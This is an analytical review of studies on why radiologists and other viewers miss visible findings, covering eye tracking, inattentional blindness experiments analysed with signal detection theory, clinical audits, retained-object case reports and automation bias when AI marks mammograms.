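The comparison with the untrained group is weak evidence for DiGirolamo and colleagues' claim that training in radiology explains the effect. The untrained group looked at missed nodules for 17 milliseconds longer than at normal tissue (197 compared with 180, p = .64). By the same calculation, their true difference could be anywhere from 70 milliseconds shorter to about 105 longer, a range that includes the radiologists' 53. A significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differed. The pupil results are even noisier. The untrained group's pupils were smaller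 at the missed nodules, and the gap was about three times as large as the radiologists' but not significant.

An earlier conference presentation from Massachusetts, which the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported in 2016, also found that radiologists looked longer at undetected nodules and that students did not. It involved 12 radiologists and 12 first-year medical students, but used the same numbers of normal scans, abnormal scans and nodules as the 2025 paper, so the two may share some data. They should not count as independent evidence unless they used different readers.

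DiGirolamo designed the method to rule out the possibility that radiologists looked longer at missed nodules because they had noticed them, considered them and decided they were harmless. According to Radiology Business' *Unconscious detection*, a report on his 2016 presentation, the radiologists left-clicked on anything they thought was a nodule and right-clicked on anything they had considered but rejected. They right-clicked about 60 times per image, apparently meaning per scan, so they were not reluctant to do it. If the researchers left all of those places out of the analysis, deliberation is unlikely to explain the longer looks.

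A very quick judgement is harder to rule out. The radiologists in the study that Diagnostic Imaging described averaged 376 saccades, far more than 60, so they can't have clicked on everything they looked at. A radiologist who thinks "vessel" for a fifth of a second may not feel that they considered a nodule. Such a judgement would be conscious but too brief to remember or report.

Radiologists may also have looked longer at missed nodules largely because they were searching for small white spots, and people doing that tend to look at harmless spots too. The same place on a normal scan may contain only plain lung, with no spot to look at. A fairer comparison would be with harmless spots that resemble nodules, such as vessels seen end-on. If radiologists looked longer at missed nodules than at those spots, they would have distinguished between the two in some way.

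The larger pupils have several possible causes. Brunyé and colleagues explain that pupils widen when people orient to something relevant, but also when they look at something difficult to recognise. Alertness could also play a part. The nine scans contained 16 nodules, so at least some scans had more than one, and a radiologist who had just found one nodule might be more alert for the rest of that scan, including when they looked at a nodule they went on to miss. Comparing missed nodules with healthy tissue in the same scan would remove most of this effect.

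DiGirolamo also said in 2016 that radiologists' arousal rose when a scan contained a nodule that their eyes never landed on. This would be expected if they were responding to the scan as a whole. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments in which radiologists who saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal breasts better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality. A vague sense that something is wrong could make a radiologist more alert everywhere on the scan.

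*Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* provides better evidence that nodules can attract attention quickly. Radiologists saw chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds during a task in which the nodules were irrelevant. The nodule's location drew their attention, but not the attention of people without their training. The researchers did not know whether the radiologists were aware of the nodules, so the result supports rapid detection more than unconscious detection.

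*Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules*, a conference abstract by DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2023), reports that a machine-learning program located 78% of missed nodules using only gaze and pupil measurements. That figure means little unless we also know how many healthy places the program flagged, because a program that flagged 78% of the lung at random would do just as well.

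Microsaccades are small, mostly involuntary jumps that the eyes make during a fixation. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 26 people, including 17 radiologists and trainees, as they searched 148 chest X-rays with one nodule in each. People made more microsaccades per fixation on the nodule than elsewhere when they found it, but not when they missed it.

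If people always registered missed nodules unconsciously, one might expect some increase in microsaccades. But failed trials had few fixations near the nodule, so a small increase would have been easy to overlook. Participants also had to look at the nodule while pressing a button to report it, so the microsaccades may have followed recognition rather than helped produce it.

### Missing an easily recognisable target

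Much of the uncertainty about missed nodules arises because they are hard to recognise. For their conference poster *Fixated but Failed to See*, Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell (2026) reduced this difficulty by using pictures of people, animals and objects that anyone could identify. Participants could look back at examples of the targets at any time, so they had little reason to forget what they were searching for.

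Nir and colleagues classified 26.2% of visits to a target as recognition errors, in which the participant looked at the target but did not recognise it. The estimated rate was 25% for colour pictures and 32% for greyscale ones. It was about 20 percentage points higher for people and animals than for inanimate objects.

These are rates per visit, and a person may look at the same target again. If each visit had an independent 26% chance of failure, a person who looked at every target twice would miss only about 7% of them, so the rate cannot be compared directly with the share of nodules that radiologists miss. Nir and colleagues mention other studies in which the chance of looking at a target without reporting it ranged from 2 to 34%, depending on the target and how common it was.

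The participants expected the targets, so these errors are not inattentional blindness. But they make it more plausible that a radiologist could look directly at an obvious abnormality without recognising it. They also favour one explanation of why people miss categorical targets in mixed hybrid search. Wu and Wolfe had predicted in 2019 that eye tracking would show people looking at an elephant and still failing to report an animal.

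### Gaze is not attention

An eye tracker does not measure whether a person is attending to what they are looking at. People in Mack and Rock's task missed objects they were looking directly at, and a radiologist whose gaze rests on a breast mass may likewise be attending to the edge of the lung.

People can also take in something they never look at directly. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short to look around the image, and they still classified about 70% correctly. So even a search error, the most clear-cut of the three kinds, does not prove that the reader took in nothing about the abnormality.

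Researchers can learn more by asking readers to record what they notice as they go. In *From Image to Diagnosis*, Brunyé, Balla and colleagues (2023) had 90 pathologists and trainees each examine 14 slides of breast tissue. Experts had already agreed on the most important region of each slide. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked while they outlined the region they thought mattered most, described its features and gave a diagnosis.

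This design can separate recognition errors from decision errors without a cutoff for how long the reader looked. If a pathologist looks at the important region but outlines a different one, they probably didn't recognise its importance. If they outline the right region but give the wrong diagnosis, they made a decision error. Studying incidental findings would require a broader version, because a reader who outlines only the most important region may have noticed others. Asking radiologists to mark everything they considered, as DiGirolamo did, would record more of what they noticed, but it would also encourage them to look for things they might otherwise have ignored.

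## Tests of whether unreported objects were seen after all

An eye tracker can show that a radiologist looked at a breast mass, but not whether they saw it. Researchers usually ask, but a "no" is ambiguous. The radiologist may never have seen the mass, or may have seen it and forgotten it before being asked. They may have had a faint impression that they didn't trust enough to mention, or they may have seen the mass clearly and thought it wasn't worth reporting.

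Many theorists assume that people who answer "no" when asked whether they noticed an unexpected object saw nothing of it. Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips tested this assumption in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), using ordinary volunteers rather than radiologists.

### Asking people to guess

More than 25,000 people took part in five online experiments, and about 19,000 remained after exclusions. Each person had one critical trial. A 2022 meta-analysis by de P Nobre and colleagues had concluded that earlier studies of this kind were too small and that their effects disappeared after correcting for unpublished results.

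Experiment 1 used Mack and Rock's task with the flashed cross. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the left or right edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. If these 107 people knew nothing about the line's position, about half should have guessed correctly. Instead, 68 of them (63.6%) did, and the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 73%.

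Percentages like this can mislead if people favour one answer. In Experiment 2 the line was either red or blue, and some people saw a display with no line. When asked to guess the line's colour anyway, 78% of them chose blue. Someone who always answers "blue" will be right about every blue line without having seen any of them.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates what people can detect from how willing they are to say "yes". It needs two figures: the hit rate H, which is the share of people who say "yes" when the object is there, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share who say "yes" when it isn't. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then

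d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

If people say "yes" equally often whether or not the object is there, d′ is zero. A positive c means they lean towards "no".

Most studies of inattentional blindness have no false-alarm rate, because every participant gets the unexpected object. Nartker and colleagues left it out for some people in three of their experiments and still asked whether they had noticed anything. In Experiment 5, 71% said "yes" when there was an extra object and 7.3% when there wasn't, after a small statistical correction. Therefore

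d′ = 0.553 − (−1.454) ≈ 2.01

c = −½(0.553 − 1.454) ≈ 0.45.

A group with the same sensitivity but no bias would have said "yes" 84% of the time when the object was there and 16% of the time when it wasn't. It would have missed the object 16% of the time instead of 29%, but made twice as many false claims.

The researchers also calculated d′ for the follow-up questions, using only the people who said they hadn't noticed anything. In Experiments 4 and 5, these people had been counting how often some squares bounced off the edges of the display while an extra shape took five seconds to cross it. The percentages for Experiment 5 are approximate.

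| Experiment | Question | Correct | d′ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side of a flashed line | 64% | 0.51 (0.16 to 0.85) |
| 2 | Colour of a flashed line | 59% | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.73) |
| 4 | Colour of a moving shape | 65% | 0.82 (0.61 to 1.04) |
| 4 | Which shape it was | 54% | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.42) |
| 4 | Side of the display | 52% | 0.07 (−0.08 to 0.22) |
| 5 | Colour of a moving shape | 52% | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) |
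| 5 | Which shape it was | 54% | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| 5 | Side of the display | 51% | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.11) |

The sensitivity to colour measured in Experiment 4 is probably too high. The extra shape was black or white, like the squares, and people who had counted white squares tended to guess black. They may have reasoned that they would have noticed another white shape. Experiment 5 avoided this problem by using orange and green shapes, and sensitivity to colour fell sharply.

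Of the five experiments, Experiment 5 is the closest to cases in which a gorilla or a breast mass stays in view for a while. The 2,339 participants who said they noticed nothing did better than chance on colour and shape, but only by a few percentage points.

### Does a leaning towards "no" mean that people hold back?

In the reviews that *eLife* published with *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, one reviewer doubted that the bias measure c means much here. With a hit rate of 71%, c would be zero only if 29% of the people whose display contained nothing extra had claimed to notice something. The reviewer found it hard to imagine so many people making that mistake. The researchers replied that signal detection theory has worked well far beyond the faint signals for which psychologists first used it.

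The reviewer has a point, because the formula assumes that impressions come in degrees. Suppose instead that 69% of people saw the shape clearly and said so, while the other 31% saw nothing and said "yes" by mistake 7.3% of the time. The hit rate would be

0.69 + 0.31 × 0.073 ≈ 0.71,

which again gives a c of about 0.45, although nobody held anything back. A positive c is therefore weak evidence of underreporting by itself. The better evidence is that people who said "no" could guess some of the object's features.

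A reviewer suggested that some people who said "no" had seen the line but didn't think it was "unusual", since lines and shapes are common in psychology experiments. This could account for some of the correct guesses in the first three experiments. But the question in Experiments 4 and 5 did not use the word "unusual", and people who said "no" still did slightly better than chance.

### One "super subject"

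Each person gave only one answer about noticing, so the researchers pooled the answers and analysed them as if one "super subject" had completed many trials. Pooling makes it possible to calculate d′ but hides differences between people. The 63.6% in Experiment 1 could mean that 27% of those who said "no" had seen the line clearly and the rest were guessing, or that everyone who said "no" had a weak impression of it.

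The reviewer used the first interpretation to estimate how much the usual question leads researchers to overestimate inattentional blindness. If 39 people guessed wrongly, about 39 others should have guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who knew the answer. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line reduces the miss rate from 28.6% to 20.9%. The corrections in the other experiments were mostly smaller, averaging about 8 percentage points in Experiment 4 and 1.4 in Experiment 5.

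But some people make the opposite error. Eight of the 267 people who said they had noticed something in Experiment 1 chose the wrong side. By the reviewer's logic, about eight more had guessed correctly, so perhaps 16 of these people had not seen the line. Moving them as well gives a miss rate of

(107 − 29 + 16) / 374 ≈ 25%.

The original figure would then be less than 4 points too high.

Nartker and colleagues object that such calculations sort everyone into those who saw the object and those who didn't. In their view, inattention weakens perception without abolishing it, and d′ describes this better than a percentage. One answer per person is not enough to determine which view is right. On either view, though, the people who said "no" had much less information about the object than those who said "yes".

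The experiments also lacked a final trial in which people looked for the extra object. Participants used their own screens, so some may have been unable to see a thin line flashed near the edge for a fifth of a second. The researchers reply that hardly anyone looking for a bright orange shape would miss one shown for five seconds. That is convincing for Experiment 5, but less so for the flashed lines.

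### People who were sure they had noticed nothing

Even people who were confident in their "no" guessed the side better than chance, so a confident "no" does not show that the person saw nothing. Experiment 3 repeated the red-line task with 5,296 people, who also rated their confidence from 0 to 3. Of the 1,634 who said "no", 204 gave the highest rating, and their d′ for choosing the side was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.60).

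The rest of the pattern weakens this evidence against total blindness. The 601 people who gave a rating of 2 did no better than chance (d′ = 0.05, −0.10 to 0.20), and it is odd that the most confident people did better. Nartker and colleagues had also planned an analysis combining the top two ratings, in which people chose the correct side 51.2% of the time and d′ was 0.12 (p = .059). The less confident people, who gave a rating of 0 or 1, were right 60.3% of the time.

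Eighteen of the 204 were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, but also highly confident about which side the object had been on. Fourteen of them were right about the side. The reviewer thought the 18 had probably misread the confidence scale, and expected the group's accuracy to fall to chance without those 14. However, removing people because they answered correctly would bias the result. The researchers say that the group still did better than chance when they left out all 18. They also looked for signs of misreading among the 2,677 people who were highly confident that they had noticed something, and only 28 of those gave the lowest confidence rating for the side.

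Correct guesses do not prove awareness either. Michael Cohen, the other reviewer, asked whether the object might have influenced people's guesses without their being aware of it. DiGirolamo and colleagues suggest that this kind of unconscious influence occurs when radiologists look longer at nodules they miss. Nartker and colleagues favor faint awareness as the explanation for their results but call this claim tentative.

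### Seen but forgotten?

In 1999 Jeremy Wolfe proposed that people may see an unexpected object but fail to store it in memory, a possibility he called "inattentional amnesia". This is hard to test because people may have forgotten the object by the time researchers ask about it, but asking them to report anything unexpected immediately makes them start looking for it.

Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, avoided this problem by giving people the wrong expectation. Scholl had once experienced the effect himself. He was running an experiment in which a red cross moved across the screen, and while he was out of the room, a colleague changed the program to show a green triangle instead. When Scholl returned, he watched for the cross on two participants' screens, saw nothing and concluded that the program had a bug.

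In their first experiment, the researchers had people count how often white letters crossed a line while a grey cross drifted across the display for five seconds. They told 100 people who had missed the cross about it and showed it to them twice more, then sent a black letter E across the display in the opposite direction. Twenty-nine of the 100 missed the E, although the researchers asked about it as soon as it had gone. In a comparison group shown the cross again, 16 of 100 missed the cross.

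The second experiment left even less time to forget. After the first object, Ward and Scholl told people to press a key the moment they saw anything different or unexpected. Thirteen of 100 still missed a new object, and four of 100 missed a familiar one. Some people may have ignored the instruction, so Ward and Scholl repeated the analysis with only those who had pressed the key for an earlier object. Based on their percentages, about nine of 73 missed the new object and one of 77 missed the familiar one.

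Forgetting is a poor explanation for these misses, because people would have had to keep forgetting an object that was still in front of them. The 13% is not a general miss rate, since everyone in the group had already missed one object. Using a key also does not remove bias, because someone with a vague impression of a new shape still had to decide whether that was enough to press the key. Key presses on trials with no extra object could provide a false-alarm rate.

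In *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) used many more trials, 300 per observer. Observers tracked moving items while a test item, which also served as a cue, briefly appeared on half of the trials. If they had seen an item and then forgotten it, it should have affected them in the same way as the items they reported. Unreported items had a different effect, so Rensink concluded that the misses are mostly failures of perception. With this many trials, observers soon learn to expect the test item, so these are not strict tests of inattentional blindness. But the method shows how researchers could measure sensitivity and bias in one person.

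The results from Nartker and colleagues also suggest that forgetting does not fully explain why people fail to report objects, because people who said "no" could still report some features afterwards. Forgetting may matter more in other settings, as with the drivers who seemed to forget a motorcycle they had looked at. The radiologists in the gorilla study are unlikely to have forgotten a gorilla before they were questioned, but a radiologist could easily forget a small cyst seen early in a scan.

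### What carries over to radiologists

None of the gorilla or breast-mass experiments included radiologists who searched a scan without the object and were then asked whether they had noticed it, so nobody knows how biased radiologists in these studies were towards answering "no". The closing questions about the gorilla and the breast mass were all yes-or-no, and people who have already said "no" may not want to contradict themselves.

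In the first breast-mass study, 17 of 50 radiologists (34%) said that the scan showed signs of breast cancer. That result could reflect fair sensitivity or very little, depending on how many would have said the same about a scan with no mass. A hypothetical false-alarm rate of 5% gives a d′ of about 1.2, while a hypothetical rate of 20% gives a d′ of only about 0.4.

Unlike volunteers looking at crosses, radiologists decide what to leave out as part of their job, so they may see a harmless cyst or an old fracture and not mention it. Questions asked at the end of a study catch some of these cases, but not all. The question in the breast-mass study was about cancer, so a radiologist who saw the mass but judged it benign could truthfully have said "no".

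Another possibility is that readers see an object without registering what matters about it. *Irrelevance-Induced Agnosia* (Berlinger, Goldstein and Eitam, 2026) describes failures to report salient features of visible, meaningful objects. A radiologist might similarly be aware of a pale shape outside the ribs without registering that it is abnormal.

### An experiment that could decide it

Cohen asked what it would mean if radiologists who denied seeing the gorilla could still say which lung it was in. To test whether radiologists can locate an object they deny seeing, researchers could add a breast mass to a lung scan. They would randomly give each radiologist one of three versions of the same scan, with a mass in the left breast, the right breast or neither, and ask them to mark nodules.

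Half of each group would finish the scan before answering questions. For the other half, the scan would disappear as soon as they scrolled past where the mass was or would have been. Everyone would then say whether they had noticed anything apart from nodules, including anything they would have left out of a report, and how sure they were. Next, they would choose which breast contained a mass, guessing if necessary. Finally, they would look for the mass in the same scan, to show that they could recognise it.

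If radiologists forget the mass, those who are interrupted should report it much more often than those who are not. If they see it and consider it unimportant, they should describe it when asked what they would have left out. If they have only a faint impression, those who say they noticed nothing should still choose the correct breast more than half the time, even when interrupted. If they see nothing, they should choose correctly about half the time, and interruption should not make them more likely to report the mass. Unconscious detection could also produce correct guesses, so the experiment could not prove that a faint impression was conscious.

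The main obstacle is recruiting enough radiologists. If those who missed the mass chose correctly 64% of the time, as in Experiment 1, researchers would need about 100 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the miss rates in the earlier breast-mass studies, they would have to show the mass to about 150 radiologists and also test a group whose scan has no mass. If those who missed the mass chose correctly only 54% of the time, as for shape in Experiment 5, researchers would need more than 1,200 of them.

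## Case reports and audits from clinical practice

Radiologists in an experiment know they are being tested, even if they don't know what for. Case reports and audits describe misses in ordinary work, where a miss can harm a patient, but researchers have to work out the cause afterwards from old images, written reports and people's memories.

### Two objects left inside patients

Pinciroli and Fumagalli (2015) give the full history of the patient with the 15 cm catheter fragment in *The unexpected epidural*. She was a 53-year-old woman with repeated bouts of diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall). Surgeons removed part of her bowel and operated again six days later to look for a leak. At a follow-up visit, a surgeon noticed a thin metallic line near the midline on a routine abdominal X-ray.

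The surgeon suspected a surgical sponge, because sponges contain a marker that shows up on X-rays. But when the doctors checked X-rays taken before the operation, they found the line on every one that covered the area. The woman then remembered an epidural that another hospital had given her 12 years earlier for severe rib pain in late pregnancy. The catheter had stayed in for about a month and probably broke when somebody pulled it out.

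Pinciroli and Fumagalli describe a woman who had a fragment of a broken catheter in her body for twelve years. The fragment was missed on X-rays and CTs taken for diverticulitis over three of those years. They suggest inattentional blindness as the explanation, since her doctors were looking for abscesses, bleeding and perforation. This is plausible, because a broken catheter has nothing to do with the bowel and hardly anyone would expect one.

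However, Pinciroli and Fumagalli also point out that a retained epidural tip can be hard to see on a scan. They report no interviews with the earlier readers, any of whom could have seen the line and taken it for something harmless. The surgeon who finally noticed it was checking a patient who had just had two operations, so stray metal was more worrying than before. That fits with attentional set, but one case is not enough to test the idea.

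The fragment had caused no symptoms, but it led to a false alarm about a lost sponge, and the woman needed a further procedure to remove it.

Chong and Lee describe a case in which doctors missed the same guidewire twice in one day, in different ways. They inserted the catheter at 10 on a Sunday morning. An X-ray at 13:29 showed the wire, but nobody recognised it. A second X-ray at 17:27 showed that it had moved up towards the neck, but the clinicians mistook the long line for an imaging artefact. An intensive care doctor identified it at the Monday morning conference, about 24 hours after the insertion. The first miss could be inattentional blindness, but the second was a misjudgement. Someone who knew only that the wire went unreported on both X-rays could not tell these errors apart.

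Having several kinds of doctor look at the images does not always help. In a 2005 case cited by Hults and colleagues, radiologists, emergency physicians and intensive care doctors all missed a retained guidewire on chest X-rays and CT scans.

These cases show that trained readers can repeatedly overlook a long foreign object. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because doctors have little reason to publish cases in which someone noticed the wire immediately. Chong and Lee put the rate of retained guidewires at about three in every 10,000 catheter insertions, but that rate doesn't measure how often readers miss a retained wire.

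### Diagnoses that came late

Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, looked for patterns of error in 656 examinations from 2002 to 2010 that involved a delayed diagnosis. Two radiologists reviewed each examination and classified what had gone wrong, assigning more than one type of error where necessary. According to Health Imaging's *Delayed diagnoses in radiology unrecognized due to multiple errors*, they counted 1,269 errors, nearly two per examination.

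The percentages below come from Health Imaging and from the fuller list in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*. The last column converts each percentage to a count out of the 1,269 errors.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Visible finding missed ("underreading") | 42% | 533 |
| Further finding missed after a first one (satisfaction of search) | 22% | 279 |
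| Finding noticed but misinterpreted | 9% | 114 |
| Finding at the edge of the area of interest | 7% | 89 |
| Too much trust in an earlier report | 6% | 76 |
| Earlier scans not consulted | 5% | 63 |
| Other | 8% | 102 |

The 42% is a share of errors, whereas the 82% that Hults and colleagues report is the share of examinations that involved underreading. The two figures describe roughly the same misses, since 533 is 42% of the 1,269 errors and 81% of the 656 examinations.

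Neither figure is a miss rate, because every examination in the collection involved a delayed diagnosis. Calculating a miss rate would also require the abnormal scans that radiologists read correctly. The collection leaves out abnormalities that nobody ever discovered, too.

Missed findings at the edge of the area of interest are the category most similar to missing a breast mass on a lung scan. They occurred in about 14% of examinations, if no examination had more than one such error. But the "underreading" category describes only the result, so it could also include findings missed because they were unexpected, because they were rare, or because the radiologist was in a hurry.

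Which errors count as detection failures is open to argument. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* includes underreading, satisfaction of search and too much trust in an earlier report, which together make up 70% of the errors. It classes missed findings at the edge of the area of interest as poor collection of information. Counting these as detection failures too would raise the figure to 77%, and a reviewer with only the scans and the reports has little basis for choosing between the two groupings.

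The consequences of these errors are clearer than their causes. On average, 251 days passed between the first error and the correct diagnosis, and the longest delay was 4,611 days, more than 12 years. A few very long delays may have raised the average. In 30% of the cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, which covers a conference presentation of the same study, reports 196 such cases.

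These repeated misses could equally mean that the abnormality was faint, that the later radiologists had read the earlier report and believed it, or that the same blind spot affects one radiologist after another.

### How hindsight changes the count

Kim and Mansfield's reviewers knew that each examination involved a delayed diagnosis, which makes an abnormality much easier to find. Once a reviewer has found it, it is hard to imagine missing it.

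When a screening mammogram shows cancer, radiologists often go back to the previous one, which was read as normal, and find signs of the cancer there too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) note in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that estimates of the share of these cancers that were "missed" range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows about the later cancer. Knowing the outcome could therefore account for a large part of the higher estimates.

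Adrian Brady, a radiologist in Cork, argues that missing something visible in retrospect is not automatically an error. Calling it one implies that the radiologist should have been able to get it right, and there is often room for legitimate disagreement. Experts usually decide whether a miss was an error, but Brady adds that people may question their judgment too.

Like Mack and Rock's last control trial, a review done in hindsight can still show that somebody looking for the abnormality can see it. To show that a competent reader should have seen it the first time, however, researchers need reviewers who do not know the outcome and who read the missed scans mixed in with normal ones.

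### Ribs and strokes that reports left out

Some audits start from the images instead of from known mistakes, which gives them a proper denominator. The researchers behind *Cervical ribs* (2012) went through the neck CTs of 3,404 consecutive adults, looking for extra ribs at the base of the neck. They found 94 such ribs in 67 people (2%). The original radiologists had mentioned 24 of the 94, or about a quarter. (The abstract also gives a figure for patients, 27 of 67 or 25.4%, but 27 of 67 is 40%, so the count of ribs is safer.)

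The researchers conclude that neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain and spine, must be more meticulous. But they also say these ribs are often subtle, and cause trouble by pressing on nerves or blood vessels in at most 10% of the people who have them, which would be about seven of the 67. A radiologist checking a neck for something more urgent could easily see an extra rib and decide not to mention it, and by the time of an audit it is usually too late to ask whether that happened.

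None of these audits recorded where the radiologists looked, so some of the 70 unmentioned ribs may reflect looked-but-failed-to-see errors, and others may have been on parts of the scan that the radiologist barely examined.

An MRI study that Hults and colleagues summarise comes closer to identifying a cause, because different readers examined the same scans with different instructions. The patients had bleeding in the brain, and 60 of them also had small lesions that can indicate a recent stroke from a blocked vessel. Neuroradiologists reading the scans in their normal work missed the lesions in 21 of the 60 patients (35%). Of two others who were asked to look for these lesions, one found them in 59 patients and the other in 52.

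So most of the lesions the routine readers left out were visible to someone looking for them. The comparison uses the same logic as the second breast-mass study, but these misses happened in clinical practice.

The gap may still overstate what the routine readers failed to see. Three readers decided which patients had lesions, and if they used the two research readings to decide, the result would have favoured the research readers. People looking for one thing also tend to accept more doubtful spots, so a fair comparison needs their false alarms as well as their hits. Some routine readers may also have noticed a tiny lesion beside a large haemorrhage and left it out of the report.

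The researchers attributed the misses to inattentional blindness. That is hard to accept on the strict definition, which requires the missed object to be unexpected. The lesions appeared on a type of MRI that doctors use to look for recent strokes, so a neuroradiologist would have had some reason to expect them. Satisfaction of search is at least as good an explanation, since every patient had an obvious haemorrhage for the reader to find first.

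### Known cancers in a clinic's ordinary work

Evans and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight by choosing the cases in advance. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 from women who had stayed free of it for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these to the normal screening work of a Boston hospital under invented names. Fourteen breast imaging specialists took part, and only one of them read each added mammogram. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

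Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. In this session, half of the cases had cancer. To keep memory from affecting the result, Evans and colleagues excluded a radiologist's reading of any case they had already read in the clinic.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic (15 of 50) and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so none was impossible to detect. With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, but even the low end is above the laboratory rate of 12%.

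This is a much better measure than an audit can provide, but 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate. Evans and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, and some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal. The radiologists had also agreed to be in the study, and whenever they tried to file an abnormal report on a test case, they learned that it was a test. If this made them more careful, they would otherwise have missed more cancers.

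Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), calculated here using signal detection theory, help show what changed. A higher c means the radiologists were less willing to call a mammogram abnormal.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists were more willing to report cancer in the laboratory, which is how the prevalence effect usually works. But they also seem to have been better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If only their willingness had changed and d′, which measures that ability, had stayed at 1.37, they would have missed about 23% of the cancers at the laboratory's false-alarm rate, not 12%.

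This apparent improvement may be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a p-value of about .16 for the difference in d′ and about .004 for the difference in c. The evidence for a change in willingness is considerably stronger than the evidence for this improvement.

Besides the rarity of cancer, the clinic and the laboratory differed in the consequences of a false alarm. In the clinic, calling a healthy woman back means more tests and worry for her, while in the laboratory a false alarm affects no patient. A radiologist who took this into account would report fewer doubtful cases in the clinic, and so would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as these radiologists did. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder with apparently real patients than in an experiment.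 That is reasonable, but it does not address the consequences of false alarms.

A version without this problem would be hard to run. A laboratory session with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms, which would take 150 hours to read at the speed of the original session. In a clinic, readers would notice if half of the women had cancer.

Simpler experiments can vary only how rare the targets are. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10% and 30% when they appeared on 1%. It also cites studies in which readers detected fewer blood clots in the lung and fewer wrist fractures when these were less common. Rarity probably explains at least part of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory,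 though the consequences of false alarms may also explain some of it.

The radiologists were looking for breast cancer and knew that any mammogram might contain it, so none of this is inattentional blindness. A radiologist may attend to the right spot and still hesitate to call it cancer because cancer is rare.

Outside screening, it is much harder to tell whether doctors miss something because it is rare or because it is irrelevant to the question they are trying to answer. A retained guidewire is rare, and it is irrelevant to most of the questions doctors use an X-ray to answer. Guidewires are retained in three in 10,000 insertions, so a doctor who remembered to check for one would look at more than 3,000 patients for each wire. Retained wires are therefore about ten times rarer than cancer in breast screening, and rarity alone might explain why even a doctor who was checking missed one.

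Evans and colleagues' method could help separate these causes. Researchers could add the same few chest CTs with a visible breast mass to the work of many radiologists, keeping these cases equally rare for everyone. Half the radiologists would receive a request mentioning a breast lump, and the other half would receive one mentioning only a cough. If both groups often missed the mass, rarity or difficulty would be the better explanation. If only the second group did, the cause would lie in what the request had led them to look for.

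## Reader studies in which AI has marked the image first

A radiologist may overlook a breast mass when the scan request mentions only a cough. AI marks on the image could have a similar effect, because they also suggest where to look and what to look for. The AI system may miss a cancer or mark a harmless spot, and the scan may show a disease the system was not built to detect.

When a reader misses a cancer that the AI left unmarked on a screening mammogram, the miss may be a looked-but-failed-to-see error. It is not inattentional blindness, because the reader was looking for cancer. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion, may have contributed, since the absence of a mark implies that there is nothing to find. The same bias could make a reader report a harmless spot that the AI marked, but then the reader has not overlooked anything.

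Strict inattentional blindness is most likely when the AI isn't designed to detect the abnormality. If an AI marks lung nodules on a chest CT, a radiologist checking the marks might not notice a breast mass. Researchers have studied this situation much less than the other two.

### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read the same 60 with an AI product made by Lunit. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored at least 10. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze in both rounds.

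Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI missed 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they reported) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader therefore found 10 of the 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of .002 for this drop. If the test compared one pair of scores per reader, .002 is the lowest p-value possible with 10 readers, and it means that all 10 did worse with AI.

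Every reader worked without AI first, so something other than the AI may have changed between the rounds. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, since remembering a mammogram from six weeks earlier should make its cancer easier to find. But readers may have become more reluctant to call any mammogram abnormal. Having half of the readers start with AI would have helped to separate that change from the effect of the AI.

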